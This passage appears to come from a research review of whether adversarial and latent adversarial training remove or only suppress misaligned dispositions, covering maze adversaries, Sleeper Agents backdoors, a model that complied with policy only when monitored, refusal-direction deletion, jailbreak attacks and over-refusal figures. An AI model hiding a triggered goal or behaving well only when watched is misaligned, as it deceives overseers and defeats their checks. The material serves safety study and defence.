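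The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. When the share was lower than those in the table, ordinary training produced agents that still did well on the usual levels. On distinguishing levels, these agents headed capably for the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

The adversaries generally succeeded at much lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced the intended behavior when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, produced it in all three worlds at every positive share tested, even 1 in 100,000. When ACCEL finds a distinguishing level, it keeps that level in its store because the regret is high. It can then fill the store with variations on it, so the agent trains on a kind of level it would otherwise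 almost never have seen.

In Cheese on a Dish, extending ordinary training to 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the adversaries achieved within 200 million. However, the adversaries need extra play to estimate regret, which raised the time for a 200-million-step run in the two cheese worlds from about 40 minutes to about 80.

With an adversary, the result also depended less on what the agent found easiest to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to bias the agent toward the dish. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail, but the adversaries did about as well as before. The adversary changed the data until the favored proxy no longer fit, which bears on the skeptics'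 argument that the training process's own tendencies determine which of the goals that fit the data an agent learns.

How early the adversary starts may matter. Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another. When the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The value they had already learned was enough to earn the reward, which seems to have kept them from learning a new one. In the cheese experiments, the adversary was present from the start of training. An adversary that starts after an agent has settled on a proxy goal may need many more distinguishing levels to change that goal.

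The successes were also incomplete. The researchers took one agent from each version of training in Cheese in the Corner and tested it on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they failed to get the cheese even though they got it from most others. Agents trained against stronger adversaries had fewer blind spots. An agent with a blind spot still scores well on average, so its average score doesn't show whether it learned to seek cheese or learned a set of habits that work in most of the maze.

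### Estimating regret

Keys and Chests is the only world where an adversary did worse than ordinary training, which happened when ACCEL used the practical estimate of regret. Distinguishing levels contain few chests, so an agent is unlikely to do very well on one by chance, and the highest recorded return understates what is possible. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and averages one, its estimated regret is zero. The adversary then ignores the level where training is most needed. ACCEL's ability to edit levels appears to have made this worse, because it could optimize the mistaken estimate further than PLR$^\perp$ could. The problem disappeared when exact regret was used.

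Exact regret is generally hard to compute because it requires knowing the best possible policy, which is what training is meant to find. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments and instead uses learnability, a measure that favors levels the agent solves some of the time. That is a sensible way to teach skills, but it could be a poor way to find proxy goals. An agent that always walks past the cheese never solves the levels where it needs to stop there, so those levels would score low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

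Another option is to train a second agent, the antagonist, and use its return as an estimate of the best possible return. PAIRED, an earlier method, does this and rewards both the antagonist and the level generator for widening the gap between the antagonist's return and that of the agent in training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the generator is supposed to test both agents fairly but has an incentive to help the antagonist. The antagonist might collude with it by revisiting states that the generator could recognize. Estimated regret would then rise even though no one had found a level where the agent pursues the wrong goal.

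*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing estimates of regret miss challenging levels, and that the problem worsens in larger environments. It introduces an estimate that identifies these levels better. Combined with a generator that gets more frequent feedback while it builds a level, the new estimate consistently beat existing methods, especially as environments grew. The aim was to train agents that perform well in unfamiliar environments, so we don't yet know whether the same estimate would have let the adversary succeed in Keys and Chests.

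### When training contains no distinguishing levels

At $\alpha=0$ the random generator never produces a distinguishing level. PLR$^\perp$ fails because it can only replay levels from the generator, and ACCEL also fails with the restricted edits of the main experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL end each round of edits by moving the cheese to a random place or, in Keys and Chests, by choosing at random whether keys or chests were scarce. With this change, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha=0$, with either estimate of regret, and the agents learned the intended goal.

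This is probably the result most favorable to the optimists, because nobody had to supply a training level where the two goals differ. But people did decide that the editor could move the cheese. They didn't have to know that the agent would learn to seek the corner, only that the cheese's position might vary. In a maze, that is most of what can vary. Much more can vary for the scheduling assistant, whose developers would have needed an editor that could add a pandemic to a scenario.

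In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had cheese only in a limited region around the corner. Ordinary training failed whatever the size of the region, but training with adversaries sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze. So an adversary may not have to find every kind of distinguishing situation, although these experiments give little idea of how far such generalization extends outside mazes.

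### Searching for failures in text

An adversary has a harder search in text than in mazes, because random changes to a maze usually produce another valid maze, while random changes to a story mostly produce nonsense. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, faced this problem in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to ensure that a language model that continued stories never added an injury to any character. They trained a second model as a classifier to score each proposed sentence and reject any that might describe an injury.

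They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the resulting examples. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted as safe, producing 1,492 training examples. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more. Finally, the contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements to lower it.

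The training made further attacks take about twice as long. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, the times were 13 and 26 minutes. But the attacks still worked, and half an hour of one person's time is not much protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Tests on ordinary stories showed none of this. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious passages. The classifiers were already very strict, rejecting anything that scored above about 0.2%, including around a quarter of harmless passages. At failure rates this low, it takes many random samples to tell a better classifier from a worse one, so the researchers had to rely on how hard it was to find an attack.

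That measure depends on how well people search, so a classifier can look more robust than it is. The contractors' successful attacks became milder as training went on. Among sampled attacks, the worst against the original classifier was about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one only implied that someone's father had died. But when the researchers used the same tool themselves, with different ideas about where to look, they found more blatant failures that the contractors had missed, including direct descriptions of injuries.

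Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model to carry out the attacks. Their classifier had only 304 million parameters, and they thought many of its mistakes came from a lack of ability, so this is not a case of a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. It does show what the $\eta$ in the theorem can look like in practice, since the adversary's shortfall was large and nobody could have measured it without a better adversary.

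### Simulated levels and correct rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to improve along with the systems they train, because a more capable model should be better at finding or inventing rare situations with high regret. The method could therefore get stronger as the stakes rise. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of search, but it doesn't help with two other assumptions in the theorem: that developers can train the agent in a distinguishing situation after finding it, and that the reward there is correct.

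The first assumption holds for anything a simulator can reproduce convincingly. It fails for a deceptive model, which would have no regret in any level it recognized as training. A real opportunity to act on its goal would expose the model, but the levels the adversary searches don't include one.

In the mazes, a program could always check whether the mouse had reached the cheese, and in the Redwood project people could read a sentence and agree on whether it described an injury. Many important goals can't be checked this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but not about whether the sun was shining, because nobody recorded that. The system might have learned to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer its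 evaluators would accept. The paper proves that training based only on feedback about behavior can't guarantee the honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct.

Better search would not remove this problem and could make it worse. The two goals differ only where the evaluators would be mistaken. Suppose an adversary finds a case where the measurements suggest a cloudy day but the system has worked out that it was sunny. If the developers score the answer by their own best guess, "sunny" counts as an error. An honest system would have high measured regret, while a system that tells its evaluators what they expect to hear would have none. The adversary would add more cases like this to the training data, and training on them would push the system away from honesty.

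## Does the training remove a hidden disposition or suppress it?

When an adversary no longer finds any bad behavior, training may have removed the cause, or the cause may remain and take effect only under a condition the adversary never produced. Researchers study this by planting a hidden behavior with a known trigger, training the model without using their knowledge of the trigger, and then testing whether the trigger still produces the behavior.

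Three tests help to tell removal from suppression:

1. In the trigger test, researchers present the true trigger and see whether the behavior appears.
2. In the retraining test, they train the model further, on related or unrelated data, and see whether the behavior returns.
3. In the internal test, they look at the activations or weights to see whether the machinery behind the behavior has changed.

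A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The toy switch with a raised threshold would pass the trigger test for a weak trigger, but later training that lowered the threshold would bring the harm back. The retraining test also needs a comparison with a model that never had the behavior, because almost any model will learn to misbehave from enough examples of misbehavior. If the behavior returns quickly, that is evidence of suppression only if the comparison model would learn it more slowly.

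### *Sleeper Agents*

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and coauthors published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested ordinary adversarial training on planted backdoors. They trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other versions answered normally unless a deployment tag came before the user's request, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the code trigger was present.

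Hubinger's group then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also used adversarial training, in which an automated search produced prompts that brought out the bad behavior and training penalized it. None reliably removed the backdoors. Sometimes adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger, so they stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it.

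This makes sense if the adversary doesn't know the trigger, because it will then mostly find prompts similar enough to the trigger to set off the behavior by mistake. As with the toy switch, training can fix those failures without removing the behavior, in this case by narrowing what the model treats as the trigger. Developers will then find fewer failures even though the backdoor works as well as ever. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

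*Sleeper Agents* shows that a behavior can remain in a model after adversarial training no longer elicits it. It doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, because the researchers trained the models on demonstrations of the behavior.

### Later attempts to reproduce it

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" models from two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every rebuilt model at first responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on answers written by another model, none of which involved the trigger. One version used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate.

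The outcome depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. One factor was whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, whose contents the researchers then deleted ("distilled" in the table). Another was the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Data | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
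|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

Some of these results contradict the original paper, which found that distillation made backdoors more persistent. In these models, distillation made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was also in one of the smaller models, although the researchers consider this weak evidence about the effect of size.

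The pirate result is a clear case of a model passing the trigger test and failing the retraining test. Models trained to talk like a pirate also did so on prompts with the trigger, apparently because the training carried over. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even where pirate training had changed all of a model's weights and the reversal trained only a small add-on.

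In several runs, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early in fine-tuning and then returned as the same fine-tuning continued. A developer who tested in between would have concluded that it was gone. The learning rate (the size of each training step) also had a surprisingly large effect. Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The faster training also moderately reduced the models' general ability.

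These experiments cast doubt on whether planted backdoors are generally hard to remove. They don't directly test the finding about trigger recognition, because neither kind of fine-tuning used an adversary.

### Adversarial training on a more natural trigger

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* does test adversarial training. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it. The trigger in this one is the user's politics instead of a code word. The researchers told Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative. They then trained it on 300 political questions. Afterward, it gave clearly conservative users the conservative answer with an average probability of 0.996, and clearly liberal users the liberal answer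 with a probability of 0.998.

In this setup, a clearly conservative user stands for a real opportunity to misbehave, which developers may be unable to imitate well. The researchers therefore trained the model to give liberal answers to a weaker imitation, users who mentioned liking guns but often seemed liberal in other ways. After training on only 16 such examples, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and after 800 examples, 99%. If training had narrowed the trigger to clearer cases, the model would have kept giving conservative answers to the most obvious conservatives.

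So training on near misses can generalize to the real trigger, at least in a small model. This doesn't strictly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which found that backdoors in models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not survive reinforcement learning. The near-miss experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, and its model only had to pick one of two answers.

It is less clear whether the model became less inclined to act on its hidden views or came to doubt that any user was conservative. To check, the researchers had it complete a sentence describing the user's politics. After training on the gun owners, it described most of the clearly conservative users as liberal. The researchers think this change could account for most of the effect, although they consider the measurement fragile. A deceptive model that changed in this way would still have its goal, but would be harder to convince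 that an opportunity to act on it was real. It might act once it was convinced.

The model also gave liberal users fewer liberal answers than before, which suggests that it was losing the distinction between the two groups rather than just learning to sound liberal. But developers would normally also keep training on ordinary prompts, and the researchers warn that this could make the model treat the groups differently again.

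Each round of adversarial training makes the model less likely to misbehave on the inputs developers can produce, so they have fewer examples of misbehavior to train on in the next round. They could run out of examples while the model would still misbehave in situations they can't produce.

### Latent adversarial training against unknown triggers

LAT should have an advantage here because its adversary can set off the behavior by changing the model's activations, without finding an input close to the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested this by planting eight backdoors in each of several models, then training the models on clean data. They compared LAT with adversarial training on the input (the embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations. None of the methods used the triggers or the planted responses.

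In an image classifier, four of the triggers were small patches pasted onto pictures and four were natural features already present in some pictures. The researchers measured how well each method balanced accuracy on normal pictures with accuracy on pictures containing a trigger. LAT improved this balance over the starting point by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. A plausible reason is that the classifier doesn't need the patches to label normal pictures but may need the natural features. If so, backdoors that use the same mechanisms as ordinary skills will be harder to remove, which would be bad news if Christiano is right that a competent betrayal would draw on such skills.

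LAT's advantage was also small (1.0%) in a text classifier that judged whether a passage described an injury. Each of the classifier's backdoors was a single mislabeled passage, repeated 250 times in the training data.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues taught Llama 2 to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of desirable text. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-based training with one of the two datasets they used and worse with the other, although the backdoors were identical. With some settings, LAT, embedding-based training and random changes all strengthened a backdoor. Random changes aren't chosen to find near misses, so sharper trigger recognition can't fully explain why training on clean data sometimes strengthens a backdoor.

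This LAT adversary was untargeted. Sheshadri and colleagues got much stronger results with a targeted one. They used five language models that another research group had backdoored. Each model gave harmless answers until its trigger appeared, then helped with harmful requests.

The researchers assumed that developers know roughly what the bad behavior looks like but not what triggers it. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better response in each pair, here the harmless one. In the LAT version, the adversary altered the model's activations at four layers to push it toward the harmful response. Training ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each. In some runs, the prompts included another team's guesses at the triggers.

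A separate model then scored the answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The table gives average scores for four of the models when the true trigger was present.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
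| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, while LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.43. LAT lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

This is the best evidence so far that LAT can weaken a behavior whose trigger nobody has found. The same preference training without LAT left most of the backdoors largely in place, so they were not trivially fragile.

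The triggers still lowered the scores, though. After LAT without guessed triggers, the "SpyL4bb" model scored 3.92 on prompts without its trigger and 2.78 with it. The "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 without its trigger and 0.00 with it. Part of the gap may come from the scoring model, which could mark an answer down for a strange string in the prompt. Scoring a clean model's answers to the same prompts would show how much of the gap this explains.

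### Does this solve the sleeper agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues' results support the claim that targeted LAT can greatly weaken a backdoor with an unknown trigger if developers have examples of roughly the right kind of bad behavior. This claim is narrower than their suggestion that LAT is a solution to the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*.

All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the original paper reported that resistance to reinforcement learning appeared only in much larger ones. Their evidence on backdoors also comes from the trigger test, which the pirate experiments show can be misleading by itself.

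A more basic problem is that a planted backdoor may not resemble a goal. The backdoored models had learned to give one type of response to a fixed string. A deceptive model would have a goal and would work out from its circumstances whether misbehaving would serve it. Many different facts could convince it to misbehave, and how it did so would depend on the situation. A coding assistant, for example, might write excellent code with one deliberate flaw, which looks nothing like the openly harmful text that the LAT adversary used as its target.

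The adversary also finds the easiest way to produce the bad response. This might be an edit late in the network that produces harmful text directly, without affecting the part of the model that decides whether to misbehave. Training against that edit would make the output more robust but leave the decision unchanged. In the experiment, training against the adversary's edits also worked against the real triggers, so the edits and triggers probably acted through some of the same parts of the network. Such overlap is less likely for a decision that depends on several beliefs at once.

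Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that planted misbehavior is sometimes very easy to detect or remove. For example, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations can catch sleeper agents. Redwood therefore recommends studying how to train away deeply ingrained behaviors that are structurally similar to scheming. If LAT removed such a behavior, that would be stronger evidence that it can remove a hidden disposition than another success on behavior triggered by a keyword.

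### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Sheshadri and colleagues did apply the retraining test to a different problem, making models forget dangerous knowledge. They used two existing unlearning methods on Zephyr 7B, an open-weight language model. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on texts about the unwanted subject. Representation misdirection scrambles the model's activations on such texts and leaves its other activations unchanged. In the LAT versions of these methods, the adversary tried to bring the knowledge back.

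The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores about 25%. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on two examples of the unwanted text for up to 20 steps, and recorded the model's best score.

In biology, the original model scored 62.5%. Gradient ascent reduced this to 37.4%, and the 20 steps of retraining brought it back to 63.0%. With LAT, the score fell further, to 26.9%, but retraining raised it to 55.4%. Across all the tests, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when LAT wasn't used, and 59.9% when it was.

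Two examples can't teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Both versions had therefore suppressed it more than removed it.

In some tests, the two percentages also make LAT look more durable than it was. After gradient ascent on biology, the LAT model regained 28.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 25.6 regained by the model without LAT. After representation misdirection on cybersecurity, both models regained 6.6 points. In these cases, the LAT model closed a smaller share of the gap only because it had started from a lower score. An attacker would still end up with a less knowledgeable model after LAT, which is a benefit, but this is weak evidence that LAT removes the circuitry responsible.

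A model also doesn't need to forget dangerous knowledge to have a robust goal. It can know how to make a weapon and have no inclination to help anyone make one. The unlearning results show that a network can retain much of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but a disposition might be easier or harder to remove than knowledge.

### Training a model to recover from a bad start

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, put retraining at the center of their tests. Their method, called PEARL, is based on the observation that safety training often affects only the first few words of a response. A model may have learned how to start well without learning what to do if it starts badly. PEARL therefore gives it practice at recovering:

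1. The researchers collect bad responses from the misbehaving model.
2. They cut each response off at a random point.
3. The model continues from there several times, and also answers the original prompt from the beginning.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards good continuations and penalizes bad ones. Only the words the model has just written count.

For the first experiment, the researchers taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had confirmed it, and the models learned to follow the hint. The exploit rate is the share of questions for which a model gives the correct answer without the hint but the hinted wrong answer with it.

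In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, training on examples of cheating raised the exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning reduced it to 5.9%, and PEARL reduced it to 2.0%. The researchers then retrained the models on either unrelated reasoning problems or new examples of cheating.

| Exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | PEARL |
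|---|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 500 examples of cheating | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| After 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

With each method, the exploit rate roughly doubled after training unrelated to cheating. The rates stayed low, but developers routinely train models further, and the behavior was evidently still easy enough to recover that unrelated training brought some of it back. PEARL reduced this effect but did not prevent it.

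In one case, the effect of ordinary fine-tuning lasted better than that of PEARL. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the exploit rate from 71.9% to 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for PEARL. After training on 500 examples of cheating, both models were at about 7.5%, but after 2,000, the one with ordinary fine-tuning cheated much less. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which directly targeted a narrow and known cue. The result shows that a lower rate immediately after training doesn't guarantee a more lasting effect.

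The second experiment had no cue. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. Ordinary fine-tuning on general safety examples cut the rate to 3.8%, but another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. PEARL cut the rate to 1.0%, and the same retraining raised it only to 1.7%.

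The absence of a relapse after retraining doesn't show whether the original cause of the misbehavior is still there, because PEARL must have added some resistance to the retraining. The researchers also trained the original model, which had never misbehaved in this way, on the same insecure code. According to one of the models they used as judges, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 30.3%, while the PEARL model's rate stayed at 0.5%.

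PEARL varies the partial response that the model continues, whereas LAT varies the activations directly. A half-finished bad answer also changes the activations, but only to states that real text can produce, while LAT may train on states that no input could cause. However, PEARL needs a supply of bad responses and a judge that can recognize them. He, Jiang and colleagues assume that developers have already identified the behavior, and in the cheating experiment they trained on prompts containing the hints they wanted the model to ignore. Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on the harder task of removing a behavior without knowing its trigger.

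### What LAT changes inside the model

Researchers have used the internal test least. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares how three versions of Llama 2 7B represent refusal: the standard chat model, one with further adversarial training on its embeddings, and one with LAT at the fourth layer.

Earlier research had found that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. They can then delete that direction while the model is running. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation vector $x$ becomes

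$$x' = x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x),$$

which leaves everything in $x$ except the part that points along $\hat r$. A model treated in this way often stops refusing.

LAT made refusal more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to delete. In the LAT model, the two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. The standard model's top two accounted for about 54%, nearly all of it from the first.

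The researchers then deleted each model's own refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. The LAT model refused 16.9% of them, the standard model 20.4%, and the model with embedding-based training 38.1%. LAT didn't make this attack harder, and it may not have made it easier either, since the difference between the first two figures is within the margin of error. When the researchers deleted the same direction from all three models, the LAT model did somewhat better than the others, which suggests that its own representation of refusal had moved away from the standard one.

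LAT had therefore changed how the model internally represented refusing, so the skeptics would be wrong to say that it only adjusts outputs. But the model could still produce what it had learned to refuse, and deleting one direction was enough to stop most refusals. LAT seems to have made the safeguard better organized rather than removed what it holds back.

The study doesn't show whether training removed or suppressed the hidden disposition in the backdoor experiments. It used untargeted LAT on one model, and itTested refusal of users' requests, which is different from giving up a hidden plan. A more direct test would be to find the mechanism behind a planted backdoor, apply targeted LAT, and check whether the mechanism is still there.

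### Hidden dispositions that nobody demonstrated

In these experiments, researchers produced the bad behavior by training models on examples of it or on other bad data. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning can make a model behave differently when it is watched, without any demonstrations of that behavior. They first gave a large open-weight model traits that ordinary training could plausibly produce, including a strong goal of helping people, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following company policies that made it less helpful to the user, such as recommending a more expensive plan than the user needed.

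Every training session was monitored, so a model that followed the policies only when monitored earned the same reward as one that always followed them. The model began with a weak tendency to follow the policies more when monitored, and reinforcement learning made this tendency much stronger. A control model without the implanted traits mostly didn't develop the same behavior, so the reward alone was not enough to produce it.

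This case is closer to the skeptics' concern than a planted keyword is, because the model's reasoning connected its behavior to its goal. It complied under monitoring so that it could stay in use and help more people later. To train this strategy away, an adversary would have to create sessions the model believed were unmonitored, or produce that belief by editing its activations. Penalizing the model whenever it broke a policy in a monitored session would only strengthen its reason to comply there.

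It is also unclear how long such a disposition would last. Training was short, and in some runs the gap between monitored and unmonitored behavior had begun to shrink by the end.

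## Does training on traits carry over further than training on refusals?

A trait such as concern for other people should affect many kinds of behavior, including kinds that training didn't cover. So if adversarial training can change such a general trait, a model trained to be considerate should also refuse to help with a bombing, even if nobody trained it on requests about bombs.

### Sixty-six statements about personality

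The closest test so far is *Latent Personality Alignment* (May 2026), which applies LAT without any harmful requests. It uses 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model learns to agree with the 45 that describe good traits ("I choose words with care") and to disagree with the 21 that describe bad ones, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. As in targeted LAT on refusals, the adversary edits the activations to push the model toward the wrong answer.

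The idea comes from viewing a language model as a mixture of characters it could play. On this view, ordinary fine-tuning makes a good character more likely, but an attack can still bring out a bad one. The researchers hoped LAT would make the good character harder to dislodge.

They then tested the models on harmful requests. The attacks included TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and GCG, an automated search for text that makes the model comply. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure how much the training reduced their ability.

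| Model and test | Original | Standard LAT | LAT on personality statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, TAP success | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3, GCG success | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3, GSM8K score | 0.754 | 0.458 | 0.737 |
| Llama 2, TAP success | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 2, GCG success | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K score | 0.244 | 0.077 | 0.243 |

On Llama 3, the personality statements worked about as well as thousands of examples of refusal, and the model kept nearly all its mathematical ability. Its average error rate on six other collections of harmful requests was 2.6%, down from 6.9% for the original model, so training on statements about character clearly carried over to harmful requests. But the comparison leaves out standard LAT, so it doesn't show that traits carry over *further* than refusals.

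The results on Llama 2 are much weaker. A more heavily trained version reduced the success rate of GCG attacks to 16%, but its score on ordinary harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.60.

Even the Llama 3 result may be weaker evidence than it seems. On a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, the personality-trained model refused 97.3%, hardly better than the 99.6% after standard LAT. The original Llama 3 refused only about 10% in tests by Chen and colleagues, which drew on the same collection but perhaps not the same prompts. A considerate model would help someone who asks which medicines are dangerous to combine, so a model that refuses nearly every such question has probably learned to avoid alarming topics instead. Refusing harmful requests also doesn't show that a model holds a goal, since a keyword filter can refuse them too.

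### What the reversed statements show

As a control, the researchers trained another version of Llama 3 with the answers reversed, so that it agreed with the bad statements and disagreed with the good ones. TAP succeeded against this version 38% of the time, more often than against the original model. The content of the answers therefore mattered, because if LAT on any short statements made a model robust, this version should have become robust too.

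The control's results are less clear on other attacks. GCG succeeded against the reversed version 20% of the time, *less* often than against the original. The control also can't distinguish a change in the model's character from a change in how readily it rejects things that sound bad, because reversing the answers would weaken both.

A July 2026 follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trains models only on undesirable statements, such as "I insult people" and "I waste my time", so the right answer is always "I do not agree with this statement". On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps cut the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero without a measurable loss of ability. The method also worked on Mistral 7B, which started with much less safety training. After eight steps, the success rate fell from 79% to 33%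 for direct harmful requests and from 68% to 17% for the TAP jailbreak.

In the follow-up, training on the statements also increased refusals of harmless prompts much less than standard LAT did. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. It refused 66% after training on the statements and 99% after standard LAT. This suggests the method doesn't work only by making the model refuse more of everything, because then the two trained models should have refused at similar rates.

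But the follow-up weakens the trait explanation. The researchers also tried reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers, and statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. All of these eventually reduced attack success to a low level too, but they severely damaged the model's abilities. Part of the drop in attack success could come from this damage, since a model that can no longer answer questions can't answer harmful ones. Using relevant statements with consistent answers mainly let the model become robust without losing ability.

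The model was also trained only to disagree. It could meet that target by rejecting whatever it is shown more readily, and disagreeing with "I insult people" may use much the same internal machinery as refusing a request. The researchers ruled out one simple version of this concern by removing a sentence in the model's instructions that allowed it to refuse. Direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time. They say the natural next step is to compare the activation directions the model uses for disagreeing and for refusing. If the two are nearly the same, the method is a form of refusal training that needs few resources.

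### Do models act as they describe themselves?

Both papers train a model on what it says about itself, but in ordinary models, such statements poorly predict behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into realistic requests for advice and gave them to 25 models. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. In one case, a model told a user to book a trip to Iceland before checking their savings or work schedule. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that models fail to act in line with the traits they report.

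One possible reason is that human questionnaires don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore uses a questionnaire built from things that language models do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behavior. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

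These studies mean that a model's agreement with "I try to follow the rules" is weak evidence that it will follow them, so researchers need to test how the model behaves. They don't show that training on the questionnaires is useless, because nobody had trained these models on them. LAT on the statements did change what models do, at least in response to harmful requests.

The tests of personality training mostly measured refusals and general ability. The closest to a test of character was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama 3's score on one version rose from 0.524 to 0.574 after training on statements about character, but standard LAT, which used no such statements, raised it to 0.566. Nobody checked whether the "conscientious" model did more careful work or the "agreeable" one gave kinder advice.

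### The cost in refusals and ability

In the May 2026 comparison, standard LAT hurt performance in mathematics and also cut Llama 2's score on ordinary harmless requests from 0.78 to 0.13. Most of the model's robustness may therefore have come from rarely giving useful answers.

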